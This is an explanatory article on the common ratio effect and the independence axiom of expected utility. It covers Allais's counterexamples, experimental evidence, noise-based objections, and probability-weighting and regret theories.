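# The common ratio effect and the independence axiom of expected utility

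## What is the common ratio effect, and why does expected utility theory rule it out?

The common ratio effect is a pattern in how people choose between risky options. Many people choose a sure prize over a larger prize that they would probably win. When the chance of winning each prize is cut by the same factor, many of them switch to the larger prize. The French economist Maurice Allais devised the first famous example in 1952, as an objection to expected utility theory, the standard economic theory of rational choice under risk. Nobody who obeys that theory can strictly prefer the sure prize in the first choice and the larger prize in the second.

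The best-known version comes from *Prospect Theory* (1979), in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave 95 people two hypothetical problems. One was a choice between 3,000 Israeli pounds for sure and an 80% chance of 4,000. The other divided both chances by four, so the choice was between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000. These were substantial sums, since 3,000 pounds was the median monthly income of a family after tax (Schmidt and Seidl, 2014, *Reconsidering the common ratio effect*).

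| Option | General form | Kahneman and Tversky's numbers | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | x for sure | 3,000 for sure | 80% |
| B | y with probability p | 4,000 with probability 0.80 | 20% |
| C | x with probability r | 3,000 with probability 0.25 | 35% |
| D | y with probability rp | 4,000 with probability 0.20 | 65% |

Here y is the larger prize and r, the scaling factor, is the "common ratio". A person who chooses A and D shows the common ratio pattern, and a person who chooses B and C shows the reverse pattern. The common ratio effect occurs when the first pattern is more frequent than the second across a set of choices, as it was in most of the experiments that Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022) reanalysed in *How common is the common-ratio effect?* In the table, 80% chose A and 65% chose D, so at least 45% must have chosen both. Kahneman and Tversky wrote that over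 half of their respondents violated the theory, but the raw data are lost, so nobody can now recover exactly how many chose each pair.

Each majority choice is reasonable on its own, but expected utility theory rules out making both. B pays 3,200 on average against 3,000 for A, and many sensible people would give up the extra 200 to be sure of the money. D pays 800 on average against 750 for C, so it is also reasonable to prefer D.

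### Expected utility and the independence axiom

A lottery is a list of prizes with known probabilities. If the listed probabilities add up to less than one, the remainder is the probability of winning nothing. Utility is a number assigned to each prize, higher for prizes the person likes better, and the expected utility of a lottery is the sum of each prize's utility multiplied by its probability. The expected utility of B is therefore 0.8 × u(4,000) + 0.2 × u(0). The zero point of the utility scale is arbitrary, so we can set u(0) = 0 and drop the last term. Winning 0 means keeping what one already owned, so a person's existing wealth makes no difference to what follows.

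Daniel Bernoulli proposed the rule of maximizing expected utility in 1738. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave it its modern basis in the 1940s by deriving it from conditions on preferences. *The Allais paradox* (Mongin, 2019) sets out a later, simpler version with three conditions: the person can rank all lotteries without cycles, the ranking has no sudden jumps, and the ranking satisfies the independence axiom. Anyone who meets all three chooses as if maximizing expected utility for some utility function u.

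The independence axiom is the condition that matters here. Take any lotteries L, M and N, and any probability α strictly between 0 and 1. Then a person prefers L to M if and only if that person prefers

α chance of L and 1 − α chance of N

to

α chance of M and 1 − α chance of N.

The usual argument for the independence axiom involves a draw from an urn, which decides whether you get the lottery you picked, L or M, or a third lottery, N. Suppose you prefer L to M. If the draw gives you N, your pick made no difference. If it doesn't, you get the lottery you picked, so you are better off having picked L.

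HET Website's *The Early Debates* clears up a common misreading with an example. Two travel agencies offer you a free ticket, one to Paris and the other to London, and you prefer Paris. Now suppose each agency introduces a 20% chance that you get London theatre vouchers instead of its ticket. The vouchers give you no reason to switch to the London agency, even though they go well with a trip to London, because you would never get both. The same page has a harder case, in which the substitute prize is a film set in Paris. Someone who has just missed a real trip to Paris may watch the film cursing their luck, and might choose the London agency to avoid that. The axiom rules out this switch too.

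Options C and D are mixtures of this kind. C is a 25% chance of getting A and a 75% chance of nothing. D is a 25% chance of getting B and a 75% chance of nothing, because 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20. So by independence, a person who prefers A to B must prefer C to D.

The algebra is short. Preferring A to B means

u(3,000) > 0.8 × u(4,000), so u(3,000)/u(4,000) > 0.8.

Preferring D to C means

0.20 × u(4,000) > 0.25 × u(3,000), so u(3,000)/u(4,000) < 0.8.

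The utility ratio cannot be both above and below 0.8. In general, choosing A over B requires u(x)/u(y) > p, while choosing D over C requires r × u(x) < rp × u(y), and r cancels, leaving u(x)/u(y) < p. The only assumption about u is that winning something is better than winning nothing. Expected utility allows both choices only if u(x)/u(y) equals p exactly, because the person is then indifferent in both problems and may choose either option.

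Risk aversion cannot explain why people choose A and D under expected utility theory. A risk-averse person has a utility function that flattens out as the prizes grow, so the fourth thousand adds less utility than the third. Suppose utility is the prize raised to some power. With a power of 1, the person cares only about average winnings, the ratio u(3,000)/u(4,000) is 0.75, and the choices are B and D. With a power of one half (the square root), the ratio is about 0.87 and the choices are A and C. Both choices switch at the same power, about 0.78. To choose A and D, a person would have to be more averse to risk when choosing between A and B than when choosing between C and D, and a single utility function does not allow that.

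The independence axiom concerns mixtures, but the questionnaire describes C simply as "3,000 with probability 0.25", not as a two-stage lottery. Schmidt and Seidl separate the steps that connect the two, which most presentations skip. Multiplying out the stages of a 25% chance of playing B gives 4,000 with probability 0.20, nothing with probability 0.05, and nothing with probability 0.75. The assumption that people are indifferent to this rewriting is called "reduction". Merging the two chances of nothing into one chance of 0.80 then gives D, and the assumption that people are indifferent to this merging is called "coalescing". A person could therefore respect independence between the two-stage lotteries and still show the common ratio pattern by violating reduction or coalescing.

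Schmidt and Seidl tested this on 162 students in Kiel, using real prizes of three and four euros and giving each student only one version of the problem. They found that reduction and the two-stage form of independence both held, but coalescing failed. A single experiment with small stakes, comparing different groups of students, is too little evidence to conclude that independence holds. But the common ratio effect alone doesn't show that independence is the assumption that fails. Mongin makes the same point, and observes that most decision theorists have blamed independence partly for convenience, because rival theories are easier to build if they keep the assumptions about compound lotteries.

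### What Allais was arguing

In May 1952 Allais took part in a conference on risk in Paris, where he clashed with a group he came to call the American school, led by Paul Samuelson and Leonard Savage. They disagreed about whether a rational person *should* maximize expected utility. According to Mongin, who went through the proceedings, hardly anybody there thought that real people did. Samuelson himself called the expected utility hypothesis "rather insignificant" as an account of real behaviour. Allais wrote his counterexamples after the conference, when more abstract arguments had failed to persuade anyone. They appeared the next year in Allais (1953), *Le Comportement de l'Homme Rationnel devant le Risque*.

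Allais used his common ratio example to challenge Samuelson's "substitution principle", a close relative of the independence axiom. In the simplified version that Blavatskyy and colleagues give, A is 100 million francs for sure (about $285,000 at the time) and B is a 98% chance of 500 million. Dividing both probabilities by 100 makes C a 1% chance of 100 million and D a 0.98% chance of 500 million. Mongin notes that Allais's original example had a more complex structure, which experimenters seem never to have tested.

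These numbers make a very strong case for the pattern. Choosing B over A means taking a 2% risk of getting nothing when 100 million was certain. C and D offer almost the same chance of winning, and D's prize is five times as large. Yet an expected utility maximizer who prefers A must value the extra 400 million at less than a forty-ninth of the first 100 million. Such a person must therefore also choose C over D, giving up the larger prize for two extra chances in ten thousand of winning.

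Allais thought a prudent person could reasonably refuse to do that. In his Nobel lecture, *An Outline of My Main Contributions to Economic Science*, Allais (1988) described the attitude behind his counterexamples as a "preference for security in the neighbourhood of certainty". When no option is safe, this preference does not apply, so the same person can sensibly choose the larger prize. In his 1953 article, Allais also argued that the chances in a lottery complement one another, so nobody should value them one at a time. In the francs example, 98 chances in 100 of winning are worth more than 98 times as much as one chance, because together they nearly guarantee the prize. Mongin thinks this argument is less natural but more general.

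Both arguments reflected Allais's objection that expected utility, as an average, ignores how widely the "psychological values" of the outcomes are spread around their mean. He proposed that the value of a lottery should also depend on this spread, according to HET Website. As a made-up example, let u(4,000) be 1 and u(3,000) be 0.78, and suppose a person reduces the value of each lottery by 0.06 times the standard deviation of its utilities. A has no spread, so its value stays at 0.78, while B drops from 0.80 to 0.776. C drops from 0.195 to about 0.175, and D from 0.200 to 0.176. The person chooses A and D because moving from A to B adds a lot of spread, while moving from C to D adds very little.

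None of this would persuade someone who already considers independence part of rationality. Allais deliberately used a less demanding definition. As Mongin reconstructs it, a rational person ranks the options consistently, uses objective probabilities where they exist, and never prefers a lottery that offers a worse chance of reaching every level of winnings. The common ratio pattern breaks none of these rules. Allais also proposed an "experimental definition" of rationality, based on how people generally accepted as rational actually choose, and in 1952 he surveyed about a hundred people with a good training in probability. In his Nobel lecture he claimed that expected utility could not account for the answers of any of them. Mongin is more skeptical of the survey, noting that Allais followed no rigorous principle in selecting the sample, designed most of the questions to measure utility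 curves, and published little beyond averages and proportions, more than 25 years later. Whether rationality requires independence is still disputed.

### The probability triangle

Economists often illustrate the argument with a triangle diagram due to Jacob Marschak. It represents lotteries over three fixed outcomes (nothing, x and y), with the chance of nothing on the horizontal axis and the chance of y on the vertical axis. The chance of x is whatever is left. With Kahneman and Tversky's numbers, A is at (0, 0), B at (0.2, 0.8), C at (0.75, 0) and D at (0.8, 0.2). The line from A to B has a slope of 0.8/0.2 = 4, and the line from C to D has the same slope, 0.2/0.05 = 4. Scaling down the chances of x and y by the same factor shortens the line and moves it towards the bottom right corner without changing its slope.

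Now draw indifference lines, each joining lotteries that the person finds equally good, with better lotteries up and to the left. For an expected utility maximizer, HET Website derives their slope as

[u(x) − u(0)] / [u(y) − u(x)].

That expression contains no probabilities, so the lines are straight and parallel across the whole triangle. A person whose lines have a slope above 4 prefers A to B and C to D, and one whose lines have a slope below 4 prefers B and D. Someone who cares only about average winnings has lines with a slope of 3,000/1,000 = 3, and so picks B and D. Risk aversion makes the lines steeper by the same amount everywhere. Independence therefore rules out the common ratio pattern, which requires lines that fan out, with slopes above 4 near A and B and below 4 near C and D.

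Allais's other counterexample, usually called "the Allais paradox", involves no scaling. The first choice is between 100 million francs for sure and a lottery paying 500 million with probability 0.10, 100 million with probability 0.89 and nothing with probability 0.01. The second is between 100 million with probability 0.11 and 500 million with probability 0.10. Allais expected very prudent people to choose the sure 100 million in the first and the 10% chance of 500 million in the second. Both options in the first choice include an 89% chance of 100 million, which the second choice replaces with nothing, so the reversal is called the common consequence effect. Independence rules it out too. Kenneth MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson, who named both effects in 1979, found more violations in the common ratio problems and thought those had the better claim to be called a paradox, if either did.

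## Do people really have these preferences, or are their choices noisy?

MacCrimmon and Larsson had fewer than twenty people answering each question, but many larger experiments followed. Blavatskyy and colleagues gathered 143 designs from 39 articles, with 14,909 pairs of choices in total. The common ratio effect appeared in 85 of the designs (59.4%) and the reverse pattern in 15 (10.5%). In the other 43 (30.1%), neither pattern was significantly more frequent than the other.

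How often people show the common ratio pattern depends heavily on the numbers the experimenter picks, above all the scaling factor, r. In the reanalysis, each cut of 0.1 in r raised the probability of the pattern by about five percentage points. In MacCrimmon and Larsson's hypothetical choice between $1 million for sure and an 80% chance of $5 million, 7 of 18 people showed the pattern when r was 0.75, and 12 of 18 did when r was 0.1.

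Changing the size of the smaller prize can reverse the effect. In a 2010 experiment by Blavatskyy, 93 students chose between a sure prize and a 75% chance of $40, and then between the same prizes with both probabilities divided by three. When the sure prize was $35, 14 students showed the common ratio pattern and 6 showed the reverse. When it was $15, 5 showed the common ratio pattern and 31 showed the reverse.

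People were about 21 percentage points more likely to show the pattern when the experimenter listed simple probabilities than when the same lotteries appeared as frequencies or in two stages. Larger hypothetical prizes made the pattern slightly more likely, while larger real prizes seemed to make it less likely. The result for real prizes loses statistical significance once the analysis allows for similarities between experiments in the same country. Real prizes were also generally small, with a median top prize of $34.

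### How noise can imitate a preference

People who face the same choice twice often choose differently. In 2005 the economist Graham Loomes warned that this noise could produce the common ratio effect among people who have no common ratio preference. Dividing both probabilities by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four. C and D are therefore harder to tell apart than A and B, and people will make more mistakes when choosing between them.

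Take an expected utility maximizer who prefers A to B by 0.05 on the utility scale. With r = 0.25, this person prefers C to D by only 0.0125. Now add random error of the same size to both comparisons, using the standard logistic formula

chance of choosing the better option = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap/s)),

with s = 0.02. The person chooses A 92% of the time but C only 65% of the time. If the two errors are independent, the common ratio pattern turns up in 32% of cases (0.92 × 0.35) and the reverse pattern in 5% (0.08 × 0.65). An experimenter who tested a thousand such people would report a strong common ratio effect, although every one of them prefers A and C.

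Noise can also produce a reverse effect. If most people prefer B, noise will make them choose C more often than A. Blavatskyy's $15 and $35 designs are consistent with noise, because in both the second choice was closer to an even split. With the $15 prize, 9% of the students chose A and 37% chose C. With the $35 prize, 91% chose A and 83% chose C. Noise would also explain why the scaling factor matters so much, because a smaller r means a smaller gap between the options and more mistakes.

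All this assumes the error is added to the value of each lottery as a whole. Suppose instead that a person's taste for money fluctuates, so the ratio u(x)/u(y) is above p on some days and below it on others. Whatever the ratio is on a given day, r still cancels, so the person is exactly as likely to choose A as C. The two patterns are then equally frequent, and noise creates no common ratio effect. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, argue that this second model, called random expected utility, is the better way to add randomness to the theory. Under the first model, even if a person's noise-free preferences obey independence, the noisy preferences they act on almost never do, and they may even pick a lottery that is worse in every respect.

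That is a fair complaint about the first model as a version of expected utility theory, but it is less persuasive as a claim about how people make mistakes. People confuse similar things more often than dissimilar ones, a regularity that Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues (2024), in *Common ratio and common consequence effects arise from true preferences*, trace to psychological work of the 1890s. Fluctuating tastes alone would not make C and D harder to compare than A and B. So the objection remains a serious possibility, and simply comparing how many people choose A with how many choose C cannot rule it out.

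### Valuations in place of choices

McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, tried to avoid the problem by asking people to state values. Suppose the larger prize is $30, p is 0.8 and r is 0.2. A participant first states the sure amount they value as much as an 80% chance of $30. They then state the amount for which a 20% chance of winning it is as good as a 16% chance of $30. An expected utility maximizer would state the same amount both times, because r cancels. Someone who states $19 and then $23 has a common ratio preference. When x is $21, they prefer $21 for sure (A) to an 80% chance of $30 (B), because $21 is more than $19, but they prefer a 16% chance of $30 (D) to a 20% chance of $21 (C), because $21 is less than $23.

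Noise can still affect both answers, and may well affect the second more. But if people are as likely to overstate as to understate, an expected utility maximizer's second amount should be higher than the first about half the time. A systematic common ratio preference would raise that share above half.

The experiment had 900 online participants. Each worked with one of three scaling factors and five values of p, and gave each valuation by going down a list of dollar amounts and switching from one lottery to the other. The table uses McGranaghan and colleagues' figures for each combination. The first number is how many participants gave answers that showed a common ratio preference, and the second is how many gave answers that showed the reverse. The rest gave the same amount twice. Asterisks mark differences significant at the 5% level.

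| Chance of $30 in B | r = 0.2 | r = 0.4 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.1 | 79 / 144* | 103 / 129 | 94 / 115 |
| p = 0.2 | 80 / 145* | 97 / 141* | 111 / 104 |
| p = 0.5 | 123 / 115 | 104 / 137* | 89 / 145* |
| p = 0.8 | 140 / 104* | 127 / 135 | 113 / 129 |
| p = 0.9 | 127 / 129 | 124 / 127 | 79 / 160* |

Only one of the fifteen combinations leaned significantly towards the common ratio preference, and six leaned the other way. In a second version, the smaller prize was fixed and the participants stated the larger one. Four combinations then leaned towards the common ratio preference and five towards the reverse. The authors concluded that there was no systematic common ratio preference.

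The one significant cell in the table, though, is at p = 0.8 and r = 0.2, which are almost exactly Kahneman and Tversky's numbers. The second version showed a stronger imbalance in the same direction at that combination, 174 to 79. So the valuations do contain a common ratio preference at the values experimenters have usually tested, but it is small. The two stated amounts differed by $1.00 on average, while a version of prospect theory fitted to the same participants' sure amounts predicted a difference of $7.84.

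When the same people then made ordinary choices, the common ratio effect reappeared. With p = 0.8, r = 0.4 and a sure prize of $20, 40% showed the common ratio pattern and 7.5% the reverse, even though the valuations for those probabilities had split almost evenly. McGranaghan and colleagues attribute this to noise. The effect grew as the sure prize rose above the participants' own valuations, as expected if people who clearly prefer A make more mistakes between C and D. The effect was not equally strong at the same distance above and below those valuations, as it should have been if the choices differed only because tastes differ.

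Not every cell fits this account. When the sure prize was only $8 and the probabilities were the same, noise should have made the safer option C more popular than the safer option A. Instead, 19% chose A and just 4% chose C. Of the six comparable cells, with p at 0.8 or 0.9 and the lowest sure prize, two showed a significant common ratio effect and none showed a significant reverse effect. Some participants apparently wanted the certain money even when the amount was very low.

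Echenique and Tserenjigmid object that valuation tests are also biased. If utility is curved, errors that average out in utility do not average out in dollars. They can get any pair of average valuations from an expected utility maximizer by choosing the curvature and the amount of noise. McGranaghan and colleagues acknowledge the problem. But in the standard case, where the person is risk-averse and the same noise affects both comparisons, the bias raises the second amount and so favours finding a common ratio preference. In the experiment, the average second amount was lower in 12 of the 15 combinations, so a bias in that direction cannot have hidden the effect.

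Counting people instead of averaging dollars avoids the curvature problem but still requires the two errors to be related in a symmetric way. Suppose, hypothetically, that each error is equally likely to be −1, 0 or +1 dollars, and that the second is 0 when the first is −1, +1 when the first is 0, and −1 when the first is +1. Each error is symmetric on its own, yet the second exceeds the first two thirds of the time. The test can therefore fail, though this link between the errors is contrived and nobody has shown that real participants make such errors. A more ordinary worry is that people's stated values for lotteries often conflict with their choices. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite decades of research on these conflicts and suggest that the noise in valuations may be lopsided.

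### Repeated choices and response times

Another way to deal with noise is to repeat each choice. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues had 115 students in Zurich choose between 18 pairs of lotteries, 11 times each, with other choices in between. One of each student's 198 decisions, drawn at random, counted for real money. In one of the three common ratio problems, students chose between 16 for sure and an 80% chance of 21, and also between the same amounts with both probabilities divided by four. For the pairs that tested Allais's two effects, students chose the same option all 11 times in only 42% of cases.

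Repetition helps but does not remove the problem. The expected utility maximizer in the earlier example, who picks C 65% of the time, would still pick D in most of 11 repetitions about 15% of the time. The researchers therefore also used response times. They concluded that a person prefers A to B only if

p(A) × F_A(t) ≥ p(B) × F_B(t) for every time t.

Here p(A) is the share of repetitions in which the person chose A, and F_A(t) is the share of those A choices that took no longer than t. The condition requires that, for every t, the person chose A at least as often as B among the decisions that took no longer than t.

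The reasoning relies on people deciding faster when one option seems much better. On each occasion, the difference in value that a person senses is the true difference plus an error. If A is never behind in the count, sensed differences above any given size favour A at least as often as B, so the average sensed difference favours A. Because the errors average zero, the true difference favours A too. The argument works for any utility function and any shape of noise, as long as errors average zero and decisions speed up as the sensed difference grows. If each option leads the count at some point, the method can't be used to tell which one the person prefers.

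It was conclusive in 89.5% of cases. Among students whose preferences were clear in both halves of a problem, 8.5% preferred B to A and 60.6% preferred D to C in the first problem. The figures were 11.6% and 65.3% in the second problem, and 14.4% and 51.6% in the third. Subtracting the first percentage from the second in each problem gives lower limits of 52%, 54% and 37% on the share with a common ratio preference.

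The mathematics concerns a person's true choice frequencies, which 11 decisions only estimate. This is a weakness, because some students will have passed by luck. In the running example, though, luck would produce the wrong answer less than 15% of the time, far below what the study found. The study is probably the best evidence so far that many individuals have the preference. The authors do not think it contradicts the valuation experiment, and at least the problem with 16 and 21 is close to the one combination in the table where the valuations leaned the same way.

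### Does a majority switch settle the matter?

Echenique and Tserenjigmid keep the ordinary one-off choices but require stronger evidence. Additive noise pulls a person's choices between C and D towards an even split, never past it. So if someone chooses A more than half the time and D more than half the time, additive noise is not the reason. The two prove that this majority criterion remains valid under a wide range of noise models, and they note that Kahneman and Tversky described their own result in these terms.

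By this criterion, 41% of the 143 older designs show a common ratio effect and 7% show a reverse effect. In the choices from the 2024 experiment, the rate is 10% for each effect.

Most of these experiments recorded one choice per person, so their majorities are counted across different people. McGranaghan and colleagues show how this can mislead. Suppose two thirds of a group prefer A and C, and the rest prefer B and D. The two thirds always choose A but, because C and D are so similar, choose C only half the time. The rest always choose B and D. Then 67% choose A and 67% choose D, so the majority switches even though nobody has a common ratio preference.

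That example uses extreme noise, but the majority can also switch from A to D with milder noise. If the two thirds behave like the expected utility maximizer above, choosing A 92% of the time and C 65% of the time, and the others again always choose B and D, then about 62% of the whole group choose A and 43% choose C.

McGranaghan and colleagues calculate a limit on what such mixtures can produce. If noise affects the choice between C and D at least as much as the choice between A and B for everyone, the share choosing C cannot fall below half the share choosing A. In Kahneman and Tversky's experiment, 80% chose A, so at least 40% should have chosen C. Only 35% did, but with 95 respondents the shortfall is about one standard error, so this result, the most famous in the literature, is close to the limit of what noisy expected utility maximizers could produce.

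Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that a test which allows for every such mixture can hardly ever detect a real violation. With no restriction on which choice the noise affects more, the test rejects expected utility only when the share choosing A exceeds the share choosing C by more than 50 percentage points. They simulated a chooser who follows prospect theory and has the common ratio preference, making 100 noisy choices from each pair. In 10,000 simulations, this test rejected expected utility 3 times and the majority criterion rejected it 9,727 times.

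This is a good reason not to read much into most past experiments failing the permissive test. It gives weaker support to the majority criterion. Every simulated choice came from the same underlying preference, so the simulations leave out the mixed populations that cause problems for the criterion. The criterion is sound for one person who chooses repeatedly, as in the Zurich experiment, but much weaker for a group whose members each choose once.

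The figure of 10% in the 2024 choices is low partly because of the prizes and probabilities used. Echenique and Tserenjigmid worked out what a noise-free chooser who follows prospect theory would pick under 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities. Only 383 of them (10.5%) produced the common ratio pattern, all with a sure prize within 20% of B's average payout. Outside that range, one option was so much better that scaling down the probabilities did not change the choice. Earlier experimenters had mostly stayed inside the range, while the 2024 experiment deliberately went beyond it. This does not explain the valuations, because a person who states an amount gives the point of indifference directly, so a common ratio preference should show up whatever prizes the experimenter picks. *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (2026), by the same team, maps preferences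 over a wider range of probabilities and reports regularities that none of the leading theories predicts.

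## How do prospect theory, rank-dependent theories and regret theory explain the reversal?

Kahneman and Tversky attributed the common ratio pattern to the certainty effect, their term for people's tendency to give extra weight to certain outcomes relative to merely probable ones. Only option A offers a certain prize, so the extra weight makes A more attractive relative to B but doesn't affect the choice between C and D.

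This can't be the whole explanation, because they also found a reversal when no prize was certain. Of 66 people, 86% preferred a 90% chance of 3,000 to a 45% chance of 6,000. When both chances were divided by 450, to 0.2% and 0.1%, 73% preferred the chance of 6,000. Average winnings are equal within each pair. If people just added a bonus for certainty and otherwise maximized expected utility, the common factor would cancel and the reversal would not occur.

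### Weighting the probabilities

Prospect theory keeps a utility for each prize but multiplies it by a weight w(p) instead of the probability p. The weight is 0 for an impossible prize, 1 for a certain one, and rises in between. A person then prefers A to B if u(x) > w(p) × u(y), and prefers D to C if w(rp) × u(y) > w(r) × u(x). Both hold when

w(p) < u(x)/u(y) < w(rp)/w(r).

Under expected utility both bounds equal p, so there is no gap between them. A gap opens only if w(rp)/w(r) is larger than w(p), which means the ratio of the two weights must move closer to 1 when both probabilities shrink by the same factor. Kahneman and Tversky called a function that always behaves this way subproportional. Underweighting uncertain prizes is not enough. If w(p) were p squared, an 80% chance would have a weight of only 0.64, but w(rp)/w(r) would also be 0.64, because r would cancel as it does under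 expected utility.

Prelec (1998), in *The Probability Weighting Function*, motivates the property with large and small chances. There is a world of difference between certainty and a coin toss, but hardly any between two chances in a million and one. Prelec then derives a formula from a stronger assumption. Suppose someone is indifferent between $10,000 for sure and a 1/2 chance of $30,000, and also between a 1/2 chance of $10,000 and a 1/6 chance of $30,000. (For an expected utility maximizer, the last figure would be 1/4.) Prelec assumes that this pattern survives if every win has to happen twice in a row, so that 1/2 becomes 1/4 and 1/6 becomes 1/36, once a change in the smaller prize has restored the first indifference. Together with subproportionality and a condition on the shape of the curve, this leads to

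w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^α), with α between 0 and 1.

Setting α to 1 gives expected utility. Smaller values bend the curve so that it overweights probabilities below about 37% and underweights those above.

With α = 0.65, a value Prelec uses for illustration, w(0.80) is 0.686, w(0.25) is 0.290 and w(0.20) is 0.256. For the 3,000 and 4,000 problem, the lower bound is therefore 0.686 and the upper bound is 0.256/0.290 = 0.882. *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) reports a median estimated utility exponent of 0.88 for 25 graduate students. With u(x) = x^0.88, the utility ratio is 0.75^0.88 = 0.776, which lies between the bounds, so the person chooses A and D.

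The same numbers also produce the reversal without a sure prize. For 3,000 and 6,000 the utility ratio is 0.543, just above the lower bound of w(0.45)/w(0.90) = 0.531 and well below the upper bound of w(0.001)/w(0.002) = 0.792. So one mildly curved utility function and one weighting function can account for both of Kahneman and Tversky's results. The certainty effect is then a special case in which one of the probabilities is 1.

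### Lotteries with several prizes

The 1979 theory can give implausible results for more complicated lotteries. Because it weights each probability separately, splitting a chance in two can increase its total weight. With the function above, a 90% chance has a weight of 0.79, but two 45% chances have a weight of 0.42 each, or 0.84 together. Someone with these weights would value a 45% chance of $100 plus a 45% chance of $99 more highly than a 90% chance of $100, although the first lottery is plainly worse. Preferring such a lottery violates "stochastic dominance", and Starmer (2000) reports that theorists widely saw the problem as fatal.

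Kahneman and Tversky answered that people first edit their options and discard any that are obviously dominated. Less obviously dominated options remain, and the editing can make preferences cyclical. A person may choose the better lottery over the dominated one when comparing them directly, but prefer the dominated one to a third lottery and the third lottery to the better one.

The economist John Quiggin found a neater repair in 1982, now known as rank-dependent utility. The best prize gets the weight of its own probability. The next best gets the weight of the chance of winning at least that much, minus the weight of the chance of winning more. In the example, $100 gets a weight of 0.42 and $99 gets 0.79 − 0.42 = 0.37. The two weights now add up to the weight of a 90% chance, so swapping some of the $100 for $99 can only make the lottery worse. Tversky and Kahneman adopted this method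 in cumulative prospect theory, their 1992 version, applying it separately to gains and losses.

None of this changes the explanation of the common ratio pattern. When a lottery has a single prize, there is no weight from better prizes to subtract, so the prize's weight is just w(p). Given the same w and u, all three theories value A, B, C and D identically, so an experiment that uses only those four options cannot distinguish between the theories.

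### Regret

Regret theory uses probabilities without weighting them. Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published it in 1982, as did David Bell independently. They assumed that people compare what they win with what the other option would have paid, and that large differences matter disproportionately, so that missing out on 4,000 hurts more than missing out on 3,000 and missing out on 1,000 combined.

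Suppose, for illustration, that a person values winning d thousand more than the other option would have paid at d^1.5, and weights each such advantage by its probability. In the first choice, B pays 1,000 more than A with probability 0.80, a weighted advantage of 0.80 × 1^1.5 = 0.80. A pays 3,000 more than B with probability 0.20, a weighted advantage of 0.20 × 3^1.5 ≈ 1.04. A's weighted advantage is larger, so the person chooses A.

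In the second choice, suppose separate draws settle C and D. C wins alone with probability 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20, so its advantage is again 1.04. D wins alone with probability 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.15, and wins alongside C with probability 0.05. Its advantage is 0.15 × 8 + 0.05 × 1 = 1.25, so the person chooses D. The preference reverses because someone who picks C might get nothing when D would have paid 4,000, which cannot happen to someone who picks A over B.

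Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, get the same pair of choices from Bell's formula. But their version values money in proportion to the amount, so it needs very strong regret. A person gives up B's higher average only if missing $4,000 hurts more than $10,000 is worth.

The person chooses D only when the two lotteries are drawn separately. Suppose instead that one draw settles both, and D wins only in states where C also wins. D then pays 1,000 more with probability 0.20, for an advantage of 0.20, and C pays 3,000 more with probability 0.05, for an advantage of 0.26. The person therefore chooses C, and the reversal disappears. Probability weighting predicts no such change, because each lottery still offers the same prize with the same probability.

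Starmer and Sugden (1989), in *Probability and Juxtaposition Effects*, tested this on common ratio problems, some with real gains and some with real losses. Changing which prizes coincided shifted people's choices in the direction regret theory predicts. But people also give a prize more weight when it appears in several states than when it appears in one, even if the total probability is the same. Starmer and Sugden controlled for this in *Testing for juxtaposition and event splitting effects* (1993) and concluded that it accounted for most of the apparent regret effects in earlier experiments. Humphrey (1995) confirmed their conclusion in *Regret Aversion or Event-Splitting Effects*.

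The example above shows how easily regret and event splitting can be confused. To explain separate draws, an experimenter might list one state where both lotteries win, one where only C wins and one where only D wins, so each lottery's prize appears twice. With a single draw, C's prize still appears twice, but D's appears only once. Event splitting therefore predicts that more people will choose C with a single draw, as regret theory does.

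Event-splitting effects, the same failure of "coalescing" that Schmidt and Seidl found, are awkward for the weighting theories too. Rank-dependent weights cannot produce them, because the weights depend only on the total chance of each prize. *The effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox* found that splitting the outcomes was enough to eliminate the common consequence effect, and considers this problematic for cumulative prospect theory. The 1979 prospect theory weights, applied without any editing, do change when a chance is split. The move to rank-dependent weights repaired the theory but also removed this sensitivity to splitting, which people's choices seem to show.

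Tversky and Kahneman had a different objection to regret theory. They gave 156 money managers a common consequence problem in which changes in the Dow Jones index determined the payoffs of both options. The two choices differed only in a payment that both options made in the same event. Nobody can regret missing a payment they would have received either way, so regret theory predicts no reversal, yet 53% reversed. Starmer notes that people may treat options as if they were independent even when they are not. That would reconcile regret theory with the result, but the theory would lose the prediction that most clearly separates it from its rivals.

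### Beyond the usual numbers

Most of the evidence behind these theories comes from a few problems. Of the 143 common ratio designs that Blavatskyy and colleagues collected, 48 used p = 0.8 and r = 0.25. McGranaghan and colleagues tested a much wider range, with 20 combinations of p and r and 2,102 online participants, in an experiment they ran in 2022 and reported in 2026.

For each combination, the smaller prize x was fixed at $30 times p, and participants stated how large y had to be to make two lotteries equally attractive. They did this for A against B, for C against D, and for A against a mixture that gives A with probability 1 − r and B with probability r. A lower answer means the participant is more willing to take the risk. Independence requires all three answers to be the same, apart from noise.

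The table shows the average answer for A and B minus the average answer for C and D, in dollars. Positive numbers indicate a common ratio preference, and differences larger than about $1.50 in either direction are statistically significant.

| Scaling factor | p = 0.3 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.8 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.1 | 5.68 | 6.49 | 6.43 | 6.00 |
| r = 0.2 | 3.47 | 4.57 | 3.04 | 4.22 |
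| r = 0.3 | 1.99 | 4.10 | 6.26 | 2.23 |
| r = 0.5 | −0.85 | −0.23 | 0.93 | 1.15 |
| r = 0.8 | 0.61 | −0.63 | −1.92 | 0.45 |

The preference grows as r falls, as Prelec's formula predicts, but the formula does not predict its disappearance at the two largest values of r. With the parameters used earlier and p = 0.8, the formula predicts differences of about $10 at r = 0.1, $8 at r = 0.5 and $6 at r = 0.8. A subproportional function allows the preference to weaken as r rises towards 1, but this one makes it weaken far too slowly.

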